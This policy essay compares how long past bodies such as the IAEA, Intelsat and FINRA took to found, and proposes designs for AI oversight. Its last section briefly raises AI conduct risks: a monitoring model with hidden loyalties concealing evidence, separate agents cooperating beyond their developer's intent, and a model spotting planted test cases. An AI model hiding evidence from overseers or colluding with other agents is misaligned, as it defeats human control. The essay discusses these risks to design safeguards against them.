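A contract, law or treaty has to be in force before a developer becomes powerful enough to ignore it. New organisations can take months or years to start work. FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, opened eight months after its founders announced it, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took more than eight years to carry out its first inspection.

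### How long earlier bodies took

Each time below runs from an official proposal to the body's founding. The time for the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, starts instead from the law that authorised such bodies.

| Body | Start | Founding | Months | What it could do at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 43 | Very little; its first inspection came in 1962 |
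| Intelsat | May 1961 | August 1964 | 39 | Own and run satellites, the first launched in 1965 |
| NASD | June 1938 | August 1939 | 13 | Write and enforce rules for its members |
| FINRA | November 2006 | July 2007 | 8 | Everything that NASD could do |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | 6 | Test models if developers agreed |

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 8 December 1953, and the agency's *History* says it was officially founded on 29 July 1957, when the United States ratified its statute. According to the US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), talks stalled in 1954 because the Soviet Union first wanted a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. That summer the United States decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary, and drafted a statute with seven other countries. To save time, they set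 out only broad principles and left details, such as the location of the headquarters, for the agency to settle later.

The small group then caused a delay. In autumn 1955 other countries complained at the United Nations that they had too little say, so the group admitted four more members, including the Soviet Union, and agreed to hold a full conference. The Michigan Law Review article *Atoms for Peace* records that 82 states met for over a month and 70 signed the statute on 26 October 1956.

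The IAEA did not begin inspections until years after it was founded. Grumm writes in *IAEA safeguards* that in 1959 the division responsible for them had five professionals, two secretaries, no inspectors and nothing to inspect. The Cold War had split the agency's board. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that the board spent week-long sessions in 1958 on questions such as who should represent China. It approved its first inspection rules in January 1961, and inspectors visited their first site, a Norwegian research reactor, the following year. According to the IAEA, American, British and Canadian leaders had first publicly proposed nuclear safeguards more than 16 years earlier, in November 1945.

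Intelsat, the satellite organisation, avoided some of these delays. President Kennedy announced the plan in May 1961, and negotiations began after Congress passed a law in August 1962. The agreement took effect on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature, because it needed only two governments to sign. Forethought attributes the speed to a small group of negotiators and an American promise to renegotiate the terms later. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, had already ordered the first satellite before anyone signed.

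FINRA was faster still because it was a merger. Mondo Visione reports that it combined NASD's 2,400 staff with about 470 from the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. The merger still needed approval from NASD's member firms, where 64% of those voting were in favour, and then from the SEC. According to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2007), the SEC published the plan in March 2007 and received 80 comment letters, which NASD answered in two rounds. The SEC (2007) gave final approval on 26 July, and FINRA opened four days later. NASD had also grown out of an existing body, a committee that ran an industry code under a 1933 law.

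The British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Ministers could do this within an existing department, without asking Parliament to pass a law. Because no law established the institute, it has no power to make a developer cooperate.

### Founding times and the pace of AI

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Suppose this length doubles every four months, and a model can do one-hour tasks when the founders of a new body begin work.

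*Illustration: growth in task length during each founding, assuming a doubling every four months*

| Founding time | Doublings | Growth | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months, as for FINRA | 2 | 4 times | 4 hours |
| 13 months, as for NASD | 3.25 | About 10 times | Just over a working day |
| 39 months, as for Intelsat | 9.75 | About 860 times | Five months of full-time work |
| 43 months, as for the IAEA | 10.75 | About 1,700 times | Ten months of full-time work |

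This calculation is not a forecast, because small changes in the assumed doubling time greatly change the result. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over 43 months, the first figure gives about 4,000-fold growth and the second about 27,000-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different trend from the old ones.

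Growth may also slow. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once developers spend a sizeable share of their computing on reinforcement learning. At METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, growth over 43 months would be only about 70-fold.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models' time horizon on such tasks could pass seven minutes by 2028. They now estimate that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it solves too many of their tasks for them to measure it precisely.

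Even at the older rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would more than double in the eight months it took to set up FINRA. Founders should therefore expect the technology to have changed by the time their body opens, though the ability to complete longer tasks does not necessarily make it more dangerous.

### Voluntary rules first

Founders can save time by starting with voluntary rules and making them compulsory later. Nguyen and colleagues note that Hassabis's proposed standards body would make its rules compulsory once its process had proved itself. But somebody has to decide when that has happened. Developers can always ask for another year to improve the tests, and legislators can cite the voluntary scheme as a reason not to pass a law.

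A voluntary stage of regulation can last indefinitely. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but three years after its founding, the country's AI institute still cannot require companies to give it access to their models. America's electricity companies followed voluntary reliability standards for decades, until a blackout led Congress to make them mandatory.

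The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also began with voluntary rules. Its *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) covered materials and sites a country had chosen to place under inspection, as well as those the agency had supplied. Much of the pressure to accept inspectors came from suppliers. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, all requiring safeguards, and it later began handing the inspections over to the agency. Supplier pressure worked less well as countries learned to build nuclear plants without foreign help, and governments needed a separate treaty, in force from 1970, to cover all of a member's nuclear activities.

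The United States could use advanced chips in the same way, by selling them only to buyers who accept inspection. That would bring in foreign developers quickly, but it would lose its force once they could buy good chips elsewhere.

A better safeguard against endless delay is a law that makes the rules compulsory on a fixed date unless the legislature publicly votes to postpone it. But founders would then need a statute at the start, which is the step they hoped to put off.

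### Interim bodies

Founders who cannot wait for governments could open a temporary body first. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, Harris and Deb (2024) urge charitable foundations to fund one immediately. It would gather technical and legal experts, help governments that are writing incompatible rules talk to each other, and publish its findings. The United Nations might later take it over.

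Their main precedent is Ted Turner, the media owner who pledged $1 billion to the UN in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. Turner set up a foundation to distribute the money, and UN officials kept control over how the organisation used it. But governments had already founded the UN, so his gift does not show that they would accept a new body designed by donors.

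Money may also be short. Harris and Deb estimate that American private foundations gave over $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That third would pay 100 leading AI engineers for roughly one year at the salaries Thomas assumes for an American regulator. Harris and Deb acknowledge that large donors would also gain influence over public policy. Deb works for a philanthropic organisation, so he is not a neutral judge of what philanthropy can do.

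An interim body funded by donors could not force a developer to open its records. Its most useful job would be to prepare for an official successor by drafting rules, testing methods and training staff. FINRA opened in eight months largely because nearly 2,900 people already knew how to do the work.

Governments can set up interim bodies too, and Intelsat shows that these can outlast their deadline. Its members aimed to have permanent rules by 1 January 1970, but the interim rules, as published by the UK Foreign Office, stayed in force until they were replaced. Talks began on time in 1969, yet the new agreement took effect only in February 1973. Comsat kept control of the system for those three extra years. The new agreement then corrected the imbalance by capping the American vote at 40% and taking management away from Comsat.

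Forethought recommends explicitly interim arrangements for a joint AI project as well, because the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. But such a project might make its leading member much stronger before the permanent talks began. In 1973 the United States still needed other countries to use its satellites, whereas a country that controlled a far superior AI might not need anyone's consent. The members would therefore have to hold the promised renegotiation before the project reached that level.

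### Powers that wait for a trigger

Governments could instead agree on strong powers now and leave them dormant until measurements show that a specified event has occurred. For instance, a law might let a regulator halt training runs once AI agents can do half of a developer's research unsupervised. The regulator would already exist when the danger arrived. Developers may also accept a limit more readily when none of them knows who will reach it first.

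Simple triggers have a long history. Intelsat's members expected to spend $200 million on their first system, and had to hold a special conference if extra contributions would take the total above $300 million. Under the atomic agency's 1961 rules, a country had to report within 48 hours if more nuclear material went missing than normal losses could explain, and the agency could then make a special inspection. That trigger was flawed because a country that was secretly diverting its own material would not report it.

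A trigger that activates a regulator's powers after a specified AI event could fail because people disagree about whether the event has happened, as METR and Anthropic partly did over the company's early-warning threshold. The trigger can also come too late, particularly if the event is an accident that the powers should have prevented. And a regulator that has never used a power may not have the staff or money to use it well, so it would need regular exercises.

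The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt cleverly with disputes over the trigger. Any participating state could complain that Iran had seriously broken its promises, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The trigger worked in law but did not secure compliance, because Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

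An AI law could copy the reversed default. A finding by two independent evaluators would trigger a halt after 30 days unless the regulator publicly voted against the halt.

### Adapting an existing body

Adapting an existing organisation is usually the fastest way to get a working one, as the merger that created FINRA shows, but its members may want something in return. In that merger, NASD promised each member firm a one-time payment of $35,000. A developers' association such as the Frontier Model Forum could demand weaker rules in exchange for taking on new duties.

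An existing body's work can also grow faster than it can hire and train staff. The atomic agency's inspection staff rose from 70 in 1970 to 270 in 1980, as the new treaty multiplied its work. Grumm, who once led the department, says hiring and training fell behind for a while after Japan and a group of European countries joined. A government AI institute that suddenly had to supervise every frontier developer would face the same problem, with far fewer qualified people to hire.

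Finally, the body keeps its old purposes. The atomic agency's statute requires it to promote nuclear energy as well as check for misuse, and a testing centre inside a commerce department may face similar pressure to help its country's companies.

### Rules that bind but can still change

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause training because no outsider had to agree. Rivals have little reason to trust a rule if the party it binds can rewrite it. But founders will get some rules wrong, and if nobody can change those rules, the body will have to keep enforcing them.

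Requiring a supermajority to change the rules blocks more bad changes, but also more good ones. Suppose a board has nine members who vote independently. Each has a 70% chance of supporting a change that would improve the rules and a 30% chance of supporting one that would ruin them. With a simple majority, the good change passes 90% of the time and the bad one 10%. If changes need seven votes, the bad one passes only 0.4% of the time, but the good one passes just 46% of the time. In practice, members also vote in blocs, so a few countries or companies could block every correction.

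A new body could require a simple majority to tighten a safety rule and a supermajority to loosen it. This suits fast-moving dangers, though it could leave developers with rules that have become pointlessly strict. A leading developer might also support stricter rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

Expiry dates prevent bad rules from lasting forever, but they also end good ones. The American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. Karnofsky's periodic resets put a whole constitution at the same risk.

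A scheduled review forces members to discuss problems with a rule, but the old rule stays in force until they agree on a new one. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1961 rules called for a general review after two years, and the board replaced them in 1965.

The fourth method is to put details in a technical annex, which experts or a smaller board can change without amending the main agreement. The atomic agency's inspection rules worked this way. Because the statute set out only general powers, the board could revise the rules in 1966 and 1968 without requiring every country to ratify a new treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, two thirds of the members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical for all members, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

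Annexes are the most practical way to keep the rules up to date with AI, but a single technical threshold in an annex can determine which companies the rules cover. Lobbyists would therefore target whoever sets that threshold.

### A computing threshold that goes out of date

Suppose a law requires inspection of any model that takes at least 10²⁶ operations to train. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed about tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations after two years and 10²⁴ after four, and the law would not require inspection of either new model.

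The table shows how far the threshold could drift before each method gives someone a chance to correct it.

| How the threshold changes | Longest wait | Drift by then | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority vote, with no timetable | No limit | No limit | Members who benefit from the gap block a change |
| Expiry after two years | 2 years | 10 times | Members fail to agree, and no threshold remains |
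| Review every year | 1 year | 3.2 times | The review ends without a decision |
| Technical committee every six months | 6 months | 1.8 times | Developers win over the committee |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that figure as methods improve. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change, normally within three months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

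A new body could go further with a clause like this:

1. The threshold starts at 10²⁶ operations and falls by 44% every six months, which matches a tenfold fall in two years.
2. A technical committee can change that rate if published measurements show that methods are improving faster or more slowly.
3. Members can cancel the committee's decision within 60 days by a two-thirds vote.
4. A model also counts if it reaches a set score on a test of dangerous abilities, however little computing it used.
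5. All the training that contributes to one model counts together.

The first step makes the correction automatic, so developers who want to keep the old number no longer benefit from a deadlock. The last step prevents a developer from dividing a large run into several small ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency set a similar limit in 1961, when it exempted reactors below 3 megawatts, but only up to a total of 6 megawatts in any country.

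This clause would eventually stop working. After four years the threshold would be 10²⁴ operations, which about 320 of the chips assumed earlier could perform in 90 days. Many universities and ordinary companies could own that many, and inspectors could not visit them all. The body would then have to rely mainly on tests of what models can do, which developers can run only after training.

### Using AI to run the body

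AI could do some of the work that slows regulators down. By 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency had about 190 inspectors and was processing 870,000 data entries a year. A body that inspects AI developers would have to read much more, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident alone exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within days. AI systems could search such records continuously and pass suspicious cases to people. They could also sort public comments and compare incident reports from different developers.

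This kind of monitoring is expensive, as OpenAI found, so a body that watched several developers would need a very large budget or access to their computers.

In negotiations, AI could draft and compare proposals quickly. Intelsat's members needed a special committee, which met three times in 1969, to narrow the alternatives before serious bargaining could begin. But faster drafting would not have helped much in 1954, when the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about what the negotiations were for. Two governments could also tell an AI mediator their real limits in confidence, and it would report only whether any agreement satisfied both. However, each would have to trust whoever trained the mediator, and the best models come from the United States and China.

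Regulators could even require that AI systems monitor a developer's managers for bribery or deception, and permit more powerful models only as the company met higher standards. The monitoring would cover people whom ordinary audits often miss, but it would also create a detailed record of private conversations, which an intruder or a hostile government could steal.

The main objection to all these uses is that the body would depend on the systems it is supposed to govern. If it checks a developer with that developer's model, a flaw or hidden loyalty in the model could conceal evidence the body needs. Using another company's model helps only partly, because competitors train their models in similar ways and might make the same mistakes. The Hugging Face incident also showed that separate agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not intend.

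A body could reduce the risk by running older models from several developers on its own computers, after testing them thoroughly. It could also plant 50 known violations among the records. If the AI finds them all, inspectors can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of violations of that kind. The result would not apply to new kinds of violation, and a capable model might recognise which ones were planted.

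People should still make the decisions with legal force, such as halting a training run or fining a developer. They would need enough time and expertise to disagree with the AI's findings, or their approval would become a formality. Older models are safer to rely on, but they may be unable to analyse what the newest ones are doing. The body would therefore have to keep adopting stronger models and test each one before trusting it.
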